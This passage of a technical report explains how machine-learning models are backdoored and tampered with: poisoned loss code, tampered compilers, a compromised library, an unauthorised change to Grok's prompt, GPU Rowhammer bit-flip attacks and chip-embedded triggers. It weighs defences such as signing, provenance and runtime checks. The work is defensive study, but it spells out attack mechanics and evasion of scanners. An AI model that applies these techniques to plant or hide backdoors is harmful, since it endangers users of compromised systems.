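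Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every sort of data with fewer resources than training a new model would take, at least if the buyer can only query the old one. When the correct answers follow no pattern, the buyer can't learn anything about the suspect input from the model's answers to other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and for now a buyer of a sign reader or a language model can't use them. Ordinary repair methods can be used on such models, but they don't come with such a proof.

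### Why it matters who trained the model

An attacker who writes a model's weights or chooses the random numbers can, for at least some models, plant a trigger rule that no efficient test will reveal. One who only supplies data can plant only rules that training can learn, and a defender with enough examples can learn them too. Poisoned data can still do harm for years if nobody comes across a trigger. But a maker that runs its own training has ruled out the attacks these proofs cover, unless an insider or a compromised tool brings them back. No scanner can give a buyer the same assurance about weights that someone else trained.

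Scanning is still worthwhile, because an attacker may not bother with cryptography or may do it badly, but customers shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to trust a supplier. A company that hires a trainer can demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that it must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that none of them controls the result. These measures don't help a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the program.

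## Securing the build, signing the model and recording its origin

A company that trains its own model on clean data can still end up with a backdoor, because someone may have altered the training program or the tools around it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov changed only the code that computes the loss. During training, the altered code copied some of the ordinary pictures, added a trigger to the copies and gave them false labels. In simplified form, it then computed

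total loss = L(ordinary pictures) + c · L(copies with the trigger),

where c balances the two parts. Training lowers the total, so the model learns its proper task and the backdoor together. The copies exist only in memory, so someone who later searches the stored photographs will find nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need access to the data or the finished model.

An attacker can also tamper with a model after training. *ImpNet* (2022), by Tim Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, describes a backdoor that a tampered compiler adds while converting a finished model for the device it will run on. Neither the training data nor the original weights contain the backdoor, so any check before the conversion would miss it.

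To prevent such attacks, a company has to control who can change its code and confirm that the programs it runs are the ones somebody reviewed. These requirements also apply to outside libraries, which few companies read in full.

### A poisoned library and a changed prompt

Ultralytics makes YOLO, a widely used family of image-recognition models, and distributes a Python library for training and running them. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker released four versions of the library containing a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

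According to PyPI (2024), the public index that hosts the library, the attacker released four infected versions by two routes. Ultralytics' automated process for building and publishing the software kept some components in a cache to save time. The attacker planted malicious material in that cache, and the process then built and published two infected versions. The attacker uploaded the other two with a stolen API token, a password that lets a program upload releases.

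Mining uses a lot of computing power, so users soon noticed it. The same access would have let the attacker change how the library trains models, and that would have been much harder to notice. In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison (2026) quotes, so a stolen token no longer lets an attacker add a malicious file to an old version that people trust.

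Insiders can tamper with an AI system without breaking in. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said on 15 May that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

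Users noticed this change quickly because the answers were so out of place. An instruction to favour one company's products might have lasted much longer. Nobody had to alter the weights, so checking them would not have exposed the change.

### How to sign a model

A digital signature lets the recipient check who approved a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The main open standard for models is OMS, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers the whole model. The process has five steps:

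1. Compute the hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration, any code and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The software can divide very large files and hash the parts in parallel.
2. Write the name and hash of each file in one list, called the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a secret key and save the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
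4. Record the signing in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, check the signature, compute all the hashes again and compare them with the manifest.

The list matters because a model is more than its weights, and many organisations sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the templates and settings around a model after the weights are signed. Signing the complete release, and checking it when the model runs, prevents this attack. For a service such as Grok, the signed files would have to include the prompt, and the servers would have to refuse any prompt that a second employee had not approved.

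The secret key is an obvious target, since anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the company's name. Sigstore, a free signing system, avoids keeping one key for years. The developer, or the company's automated training process, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate tied to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.

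Sigstore records every signing in a transparency log, a public list to which its operator can only add entries. Such a log usually hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each round. A log with N entries takes about log₂ N rounds, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. Anyone who kept an earlier overall hash can ask for a similar proof that the operator has only added entries since then.

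The log can't stop a rogue employee from signing a doctored model, but it makes the signing public. The company has to watch the log for unexpected signatures in its name, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises. A company can use OMS with an ordinary key and no public log, but it then loses this warning.

### One changed weight

Suppose the sign reader has 10 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. An attacker with access to the download server flips one of those 320 million bits, changing a weight from 0.5 to −0.5. The model reads almost every sign as before, so an accuracy test is very unlikely to detect the change. But changing even one bit of a file changes, on average, half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash. The table shows the comparison, with invented and shortened hashes.

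| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 51fa… | 51fa… | Match |
| List of sign names | c307… | c307… | Match |
| Weights | 7c1e… | b90d… | No match |

The manufacturer's engineer sees that verification has failed. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the tool prints "Verification succeeded" when the model is intact. A failure doesn't show which weight changed or whether the cause was an attack or a broken download. The engineer should therefore download the file again without loading the first copy, and call the supplier if the second copy also fails.

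The attacker could try to hide the change by putting the new hash in the manifest, but that would break the signature, which covers the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid but carry the wrong identity, so the engineer has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI", and a user who accepted any valid signature would have accepted that one.

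The engineer also needs a genuine copy of the signer's certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download it from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful buyer would get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

### Who signs and who checks

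Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It says NGC was the first major model library to offer signatures. Google's model library, Kaggle, tried an easier method, automatically signing models with the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype.

Checking has spread more slowly. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) reported that operators who download models to their servers still had to set up the checks by hand. One exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and Red Hat includes it in one of its products.

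Models need signatures even when the library that hosts them is well protected. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) points out that files often reach users through mirrors, company servers, republished copies or disks carried to offline computers. The library's security doesn't cover those copies, but users can still check their signatures. The sign reader, for example, might pass from its maker to a car manufacturer and then to a factory, and all of them can check the same signature.

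If Kaggle signs a model on upload, the signature can't reveal any earlier tampering. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on publication. The recipient should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory.

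### Most people run a converted copy

Large language models are often too big for an ordinary computer, so volunteers and companies publish smaller versions that store each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This conversion, called quantisation, changes almost every byte of the weights file, so the original maker's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the smaller version can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

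Someone could check the conversion by repeating it on the signed original and comparing the results. Programmers already do this for ordinary software, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, the usual format for running language models at home. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly.

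That result is partly due to the file format, which has no place to record the compiler and processor settings. For 148 of the models, the original weights and other source material were available. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five on another common type of processor.

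One of those settings controls rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits calculates 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.7835 becomes 1.78 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0035. During quantisation, tiny differences like this can change which numbers the program stores. A single compiler setting, which is not the default, made the results identical on all the systems that Liu and Tsai tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

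A checker could instead accept small differences, but an attacker can hide changes among them. In the experiments, scattered changes could pass as harmless rounding if they affected no more than about 0.2% of the weights, which is 8 million in a model with 4 billion. A targeted edit got past the statistical check altogether.

A company's simplest solution is to download the signed original, convert it itself and sign the result. This protects the company from a dishonest converter. The original maker can still design weights that become harmful only after conversion, so the company also has to test the converted model.

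### Recording how the model was built

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model: that it has a certain hash (an integrity claim), that somebody produced it from certain inputs by a certain process (a provenance claim), and that it has a certain property, such as having reached a certain test score (a property claim). The signature proves who made the claim, and the buyer has to decide whether to believe the signer.

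SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a widely used framework for provenance claims. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes a SLSA record as covering who or what built the software, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. For the sign reader, the record would include the exact version of the training code, the hash of the photograph collection, the base model, the libraries and the starting value for the random numbers. SLSA has three levels above zero for the build process.

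| Level | What the producer does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes a record of how it built the software | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Someone can interfere during the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Someone can put bad code or data into the approved source, or compromise the service itself |

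The Ultralytics attack shows why the differences matter. The company's own build process used the poisoned cache without detecting the change, so it produced valid provenance records for the first two malicious versions. A user who accepted any version with a valid record would have accepted the malware. Level 3 explicitly requires the build system to prevent one build from inserting false entries into a cache that another build uses. According to the security company Socket, Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had bypassed the provenance system, but William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security firm that helped build the system, replied that nobody had bypassed it.

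The records were still useful after the attack because their signed time and exact reference to the source code supported the theory that the attacker had poisoned the cache. The other two malicious versions were published using the stolen token. A user who required a valid record from the official build process would have rejected any version without one.

Provenance is harder to check for a model than for ordinary software. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, since processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A buyer therefore usually can't check the record by rebuilding the model and comparing hashes, and has to trust the system that produced the record.

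### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For an AI model, it covers the base model, datasets, software, licences and known limitations in a form that programs can search. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete lists can quickly find every model it trained on that dataset.

Complete AI bills of materials are rare. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and to score each bill's completeness out of 100. The basic fields that identify a model were always present, but information about limitations and responsible use was often missing.

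Even a score of 100 would show only that no field was empty. The tool copies what publishers wrote about their own models, so a dishonest publisher could list a clean dataset and train on another. Erfan and colleagues also mention AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the list during training and includes the hashes of the data. That is better evidence, provided nobody has tampered with AIBoMGen or the computer it runs on.

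Separate standards cover how to record where data came from. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published one in 2024 that covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. C2PA, a standard for signing photographs and other media, works on individual files. A camera that supports C2PA can sign each picture of a road sign when taking it, and editing software can record later changes. The company could then reject pictures that did not come from its own cameras. But a genuine photograph can have a false label, so somebody also has to sign the labels.

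### Training inside attested hardware

A buyer may not trust the company that runs the training computers. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a hash of the program before the program starts, then signs a statement containing that hash with a key tied to the chip. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key is genuine. If the program trains a model, it can add the hashes of the data and the finished weights to the statement.

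According to Erfan and colleagues, the research system AICert ties the training settings, the hashes of the data and the model's outputs to a proof from the hardware, and another, Atlas, combines isolated hardware with public logs. A similar hardware proof could show customers of a closed service that the server is running the version they tested.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. Training on many chips would probably slow down more, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it on the way.

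Attestation also relies on the chip keeping its key secret. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys, including some that Intel systems use for attestation. This is a serious weakness when the suspect is the supplier, because it has the server in its own building. Attestation gives better protection when a large cloud company owns the hardware and the supplier only rents it.

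### Proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs can show how a model was trained without requiring trust in the hardware. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the data, which works like a hash and prevents anyone from swapping the data later. It then trains the model and produces a proof that each change to the weights came from running the agreed program on the committed data. A buyer can check the proof without repeating the training and, if it is a zero-knowledge proof, without seeing the data.

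The proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested their system on an image network with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and the buyer could check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training had lasted. The trainer needed about 15 minutes to produce the proof for each training step with 16 pictures.

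The BadNets experiment used 8,612 pictures. In batches of 16, one pass through them takes about 540 steps, and

540 × 15 minutes = 8,100 minutes, or 5.6 days.

Ten passes would take 56 days. A maker of sign readers might accept that for a product it updates once a year, although a network that handles larger photographs would take longer. A language model with 13 billion weights is 1,300 times as large and needs far more steps, so this method is not feasible for it at present.

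A cheaper approach is to save copies of the model during training and let an inspector repeat some of the steps. How many steps the inspector has to repeat depends on how many the trainer tampered with. Liu and Tsai work out this trade-off for checking parts of a converted model, and the same reasoning applies here. If the trainer tampered with 1% of the steps, 300 randomly chosen steps give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But in an experiment described earlier, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough to plant a backdoor. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four steps, the inspector would have to repeat a share q of the training such that

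1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.95,

which gives q ≈ 53%. Repeating half the training is affordable for a sign reader but not for a large language model. The inspector also has to tolerate rounding differences, and a trainer could hide small changes within that tolerance.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

If the sign reader learned its backdoor before the company signed it, every hash will match, the signature will be valid and the log entry will be correct. The signature shows only that the file is the one the company approved, not that the model was sound at the time. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

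Methods that require more computation also can't show that the training data is correct. A proof that a model was trained on 8,612 photographs remains valid even if 50 of the labels are false. Such a proof can still rule out some attacks that testing can't, such as a hidden change to the random numbers used in training.

CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a company show that somebody else altered a model after release. But if the model was already bad when the company signed it, the signature makes it harder for the company to deny being its source.

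A company can make its signatures more informative by having each team or system sign for its own work. The data team can sign the hash of the photographs, the training system can sign the record of the run, and the testers can sign their results together with the hash of the model they tested. The release system should accept a model only if all three signatures are present and refer to the same files. An insider who swaps the weights after testing would then have to get the testers to sign the new hash.

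If testers find a backdoor in a model a year after release, the signed file will still pass verification. The maker therefore also has to publish a signed list of withdrawn models, and its customers have to check that list as well as the signature.

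## Protecting the model on the device

An attacker can tamper with a car's road-sign model after it is installed, even if the model was sound when its maker digitally signed it and the car manufacturer checked the signature before installing it. The attacker can overwrite the stored file, send the car a false update or change the weights in memory while the model runs. Someone may also have tampered with the chip or with the software libraries the model depends on.

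### The stored file and its updates

A signature protects the stored model only if the car checks it, and an attacker who can overwrite the model may also be able to overwrite the program that checks it. Secure boot deals with this by making the car's computer start with a small program that the chip's manufacturer fixed in the silicon, where nobody can rewrite it. This program checks the signature on the next program, using a public key whose hash is also fixed in the chip, and starts it only if the signature is valid. The second program checks the third in the same way, and so on up to the operating system and the software that reads road signs.

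This chain can end before it reaches the model, because engineers may treat the model as data and store it where secure boot doesn't check. An attacker could then replace the model, and the car would load it even though every program is genuine. The sign-reading software therefore has to check the model's signature every time it loads the file. Secure boot also can't stop someone who exploits a flaw in genuine software after the car has started.

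The car should check updates in the same way, but a valid signature isn't enough. Suppose version 7 of the sign reader has a backdoor and version 8 removes it. The signature on version 7 is still valid, so an attacker could send that version to the car again. To prevent this rollback, the car keeps a hardware counter that can only go up. Once version 8 has started successfully, the car raises the counter to 8 and refuses anything older. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the maker can return to an earlier model only by signing it again as version 9.

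An attacker can also keep a car on version 7 by blocking its connection. The maker can regularly send signed messages that name the current version and expire after, say, a month. A car that has received no valid message for a month can warn the driver.

The secret signing key never has to leave the maker, who should keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder might still get the module to sign a malicious update, so a second person should approve each signing. Cars may also hold secret keys, for example to decrypt the model or to prove which software they are running. These keys should be stored in a protected part of the car's chip and differ from car to car, so that someone who extracts a key from one scrapped car can't use it against the others.

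### What one flipped bit can do

To run the model, the computer copies the weights from storage into memory, where they may stay for hours. Changing the weights in memory doesn't change the stored file, so the file's signature still matches.

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign (s), five for the exponent (e) and ten for the fraction (f). The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024).

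For a weight of 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 14, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes

2^(30 − 15) = 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

Flipping the last bit of the fraction would only have changed 0.5 to about 0.5005. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes most weights in a typical network. Changing it to 1 multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. The resulting value can then outweigh everything else the network has computed, whatever is in the picture.

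Bits sometimes flip by accident, but an attacker can also flip them with a technique called Rowhammer. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can drain charge from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. The attacker needs to run a program that uses the same memory chip, but doesn't need permission to write to the victim's data.

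### GPUHammer and GPUThor

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction switched off and found eight bits they could flip. They then placed image-recognition models in memory so that one of these bits fell inside a weight. Two of the four flips they tried landed on the top exponent bit, with the results below.

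| Model | Accuracy before | After one flip | After a different flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The test had 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The other two flips landed in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The figures in the table are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but about eight attempts were usually enough to cause near-total damage.

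A hospital that analyses scans on a shared cloud server would soon notice if almost every result were wrong. Lin and colleagues' own experiment only destroyed accuracy, but they cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors, which would be much harder to notice.

When the GPUHammer results came out in July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), The Hacker News (2025) reported. On the A6000, ECC adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit per group and detect two, but three flipped bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the card changes that correct bit and keeps running.

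That was good protection when flips were rare. A bank, one section of the A6000's memory, holds about 8.4 million of these groups, so two flips that land at random in a bank have about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of sharing a group. For n random flips among G groups, the expected number of pairs that share a group is about n²/(2G), so ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many of these pairs.

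In August 2026, the same laboratory published a much stronger attack. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, hit the critical rows more intensively and caused an average of 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000 with ECC off, compared with two in GPUHammer. The formula predicts

14,311² / (2 × 8,400,000) ≈ 12

pairs per bank. The researchers found 53 in four banks, or about 13 per bank, so random spread is enough to explain how the attack overwhelms ECC.

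They then switched ECC on and attacked four banks of the A6000 again. This caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one for every hour of hammering, and one error that it silently repaired into a wrong value. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers also used the errors to gain full control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. An attacker with that control can change the weights without bit flips and switch off any checks that run on the same computer.

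The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with error correction (ECC) enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it works on all four cards the team studied. The other three cards were rented, and the provider gave no option to enable ECC. The attack caused no bit flips on the newer cards the team tried, or on cards with two other types of memory.

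NVIDIA has since broadened its advice. According to OSG (2026), whose security team advises operators of shared research computers, the company still recommends ECC but doesn't consider it a complete defence. Operators should also monitor memory errors, review who shares each card and enable the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the main computer's memory the card can reach. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Giving each customer a separate card would stop one customer from attacking another's model in this way, but it costs more.

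These experiments used workstation cards, so their flip counts don't apply directly to the chip in a car. But other researchers have used Rowhammer on phones, and the attack doesn't require physical access. A manufacturer that allows outside apps in its cars should run them on a different computer from the sign reader, with separate memory.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

ECC's overhead is low enough to justify using it wherever the hardware supports it. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer NVIDIA cards with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after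 a few thousand errors and then largely stops counting.

ECC also can't detect a change that a program makes through an ordinary write to memory, because the memory stores the new weight with new, correct check bits. To catch such a change, the device has to compare the weights with a record of what they should be.

A device can check for tampering by hashing the model's weights in memory at regular intervals. If a processor hashes 500 megabytes a second, it can check a sign reader with 10 million 16-bit weights (20 megabytes) in 0.04 seconds and a language model with 13 billion such weights (26 gigabytes) in 52 seconds. If the car checks the sign reader once a minute and reads 30 pictures a second, a tampered model could process up to 1,800 pictures before the next check. An attacker who can predict the checks could also restore the original weights just before each one.

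A cheaper method checks the model's arithmetic while it works. A layer multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs. Take the weights

0.5 and 1 in the first row, 2 and 1 in the second,

and the inputs 2 and 3. The outputs are 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7, which add up to 11. The maker can add up each column of weights in advance, which gives 2.5 and 2. Multiplying these sums by the same inputs must also give 11:

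2.5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 11.

If a bit flip turns the 0.5 into 32,768, the outputs add up to 65,546, and the device detects an error. For a table with 1,000 rows, this check adds only about 0.1% to the number of multiplications.

The device has to allow for rounding, so it misses very small changes. An attacker can also raise one weight and lower another in the same column by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. Column sums are therefore good for catching random flips but not deliberate edits. A hash catches both, but only the next time the device checks it. A device can use column sums and a hash together, and it should store the expected values where the program that runs the model can't change them.

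Lin and colleagues also list checksums among the defences against bit flips, and *LM-Fix* (2025) proposes a lightweight system that detects flips in language models and quickly recovers from them. Checks on the weights don't protect the other data a model keeps in memory. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) covers flips in the cache where a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, which can change an answer even when every weight is correct.

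### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

Phones, cars and medical devices often run their models on specialised chips, and the company that designs a product may outsource the chip's design or manufacture. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest chip supplier puts part of a backdoor in the model and the rest in the hardware.

The supplier alters at most three of the network's neurons, the units that each compute one value. When a picture contains the trigger, these neurons produce unusually high values, but the rest of the network still gives the right answer. A small circuit in the chip detects the high values, and a second circuit then raises the score of the answer the attacker wants. The attack needs both the altered neurons and the circuits. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

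| Test images and network | Neurons altered | Accuracy of the clean and altered models | Success without the altered chip | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 1 | 94.7% and 93.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 3 | 98.0% and 97.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-16 | 1 | 92.9% and 91.2% | 0.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-16 | 3 | 92.9% and 91.1% | 0.5% | 93.6% |
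| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 | 1 | 65.6% and 63.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 | 3 | 65.6% and 64.8% | 0.1% | 97.0% |

Across all the tests, the attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time with the altered chip and at most 0.6% of the time without it. Neural Cleanse's search for a patch flagged none of the models, because the models alone gave no wrong answers when the trigger was present. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version worked every time, even when the researchers gave the defender pictures with the trigger.

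A company that kept its original file could detect the change to the weights by comparing hashes, provided it could read the weights back from the finished device. Amgain and colleagues consider reading them back practically impossible on such hardware. Detecting the change would also be harder if the supplier had to convert the model for the chip, since conversion alters the file even without tampering.

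In this laboratory study, the researchers designed the circuits and estimated their size with commercial chip-design software. The circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area, and the extra power was usually negligible, although it reached 3.4% for one design. Amgain and colleagues argue from these figures that a manufacturer could not find the circuits, but they did not test any method of inspecting a chip. They acknowledge that nobody has reported widespread attacks of this kind on AI chips. An attacker would need access to both the chip's design and the customer's model, which a chip supplier may have but few others do.

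Testing the model on the finished chip is necessary but may not be enough. The researchers tested the complete system with two detectors that look for suspicious inputs, and both did little better than guessing. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* adds that the circuit could wait until a car has driven a certain distance, so a test of a new car would find nothing.

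Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine inspection of the manufactured chip with monitoring of the model in use. A car maker could do some of this monitoring by saving a sample of pictures with the car's outputs, then running the pictures through the original model on an ordinary computer. Engineers should investigate any mismatch, such as "speed limit" from the car and "stop" from the computer. Pictures that trigger the backdoor would produce a mismatch because the original model still classifies them correctly. This works only if the car has saved one of those pictures, so it should always save pictures from crashes and sudden braking.

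### Software around the model

A model also depends on software libraries that prepare its inputs, do its arithmetic and pass on its answers. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), You, Zheng and colleagues attacked image generators by changing only the library function that supplies random numbers, leaving the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release.

The generators they attacked start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by the user's request. In the simplest setting, the noise and the request determine the picture, so an attacker who chooses the noise and correctly guesses the request can see the picture in advance. In 100 trials on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, the altered function reproduced the planned picture exactly. Pictures made normally from the same request had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.40,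 where 1 means identical.

If the attacker doesn't know the request, the attack is much weaker and can influence the picture but not determine it. Similarity to the planned picture was then between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random.

You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", which is true for someone who checks only the weights. But a user who makes the same request twice and gets exactly the same picture should be suspicious. The altered library also has a different hash from the official one.

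To correct this, the researchers supplied noise from a device that generates random numbers from quantum effects, and similarity returned to normal levels. The random-number sources built into operating systems and processors are a cheaper alternative. But an attacker who can change one library may also be able to change the code that reads from the new source, so the maker also has to verify the libraries.

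A sign reader normally uses no random numbers after training, but tampering with other supporting software could do just as much harm. If someone swaps "stop" and "speed limit" in the list of sign names, the device will report the wrong sign even if the model is perfect. The device should therefore check the weights, and every library and settings file that can affect the result, against the signed release before it loads the model.

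### Testing the assembled product

The carmaker has to test the camera, chip, libraries, model and settings together, as the driver will use them. It can show a set of signs to a finished car and run the same pictures through a trusted copy of the model on another computer. The scores should match apart from rounding. This test can reveal a wrong library or a badly converted model even if the car's average accuracy looks normal. The carmaker should repeat it after every update and for each batch of chips.

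Devices can also test themselves. At start-up, and occasionally while the car is parked, the sign reader can classify 20 stored pictures with known answers. This would almost certainly reveal a bit flip that cuts accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, but not a backdoor.

### What an owner can check

Owners can do very little of this themselves, because most products don't let them read the weights or the signature.

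| Part of the product | What an owner can check | What only the maker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Whether the update came through the official app, menu or dealer, and whether the version matches the one on the maker's website | Whether that version contains the right model |
| Start-up | Whether the device warns that its software is not genuine | Whether secure boot also covers the model and libraries |
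| Memory | On their own computer, whether the graphics card has ECC and whether it is on | In a car or phone, whether the memory corrects errors and the device checks its weights |
| Chip | Nothing useful | Who designed and made it, and whether its answers match those of a trusted computer |

A version number is weak evidence that software is genuine, since tampered software can display any number. A start-up warning is more reliable because it comes from the protected part of the device. Many Android phones show one if somebody has unlocked them to install other software. Buyers of used phones can look for this warning. Owners who unlock a device usually give up some of this protection.

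People who run a model on their own computer are in a better position because they can check the file's hash and signature, install libraries from the official source and refuse to run unknown programs on the same machine. They probably don't need to worry much about Rowhammer. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* says the GPU attacks published by April 2026 were unlikely to have affected any typical user, and that ECC reduces usable memory and speed.

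A patient can't check the model in a medical device, but the hospital can ask the manufacturer which version should be installed, whether the device verifies the model each time it starts and whether the analysis runs on shared hardware. A driver whose car misreads a sign should photograph the sign once it is safe to do so and write down the software version before installing the next update, which may replace the model that made the mistake. The driver should then report both to the manufacturer.

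## Repairing or withdrawing a tampered model

Suppose several drivers report that their cars mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, and one photograph shows a yellow sticker on the sign. An engineer runs the photograph through the model with and without the sticker, and the model makes the error only with it. The maker should treat this as tampering until it has a better explanation, though the test isn't proof, since a model nobody tampered with can also misread a sign with a sticker on it.

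### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence. Engineers copy the model, libraries, settings and logs from an affected car before anyone restarts or updates it. A restart erases weights that somebody changed in memory, and an update overwrites the stored file. If people are in danger, the second step comes first.

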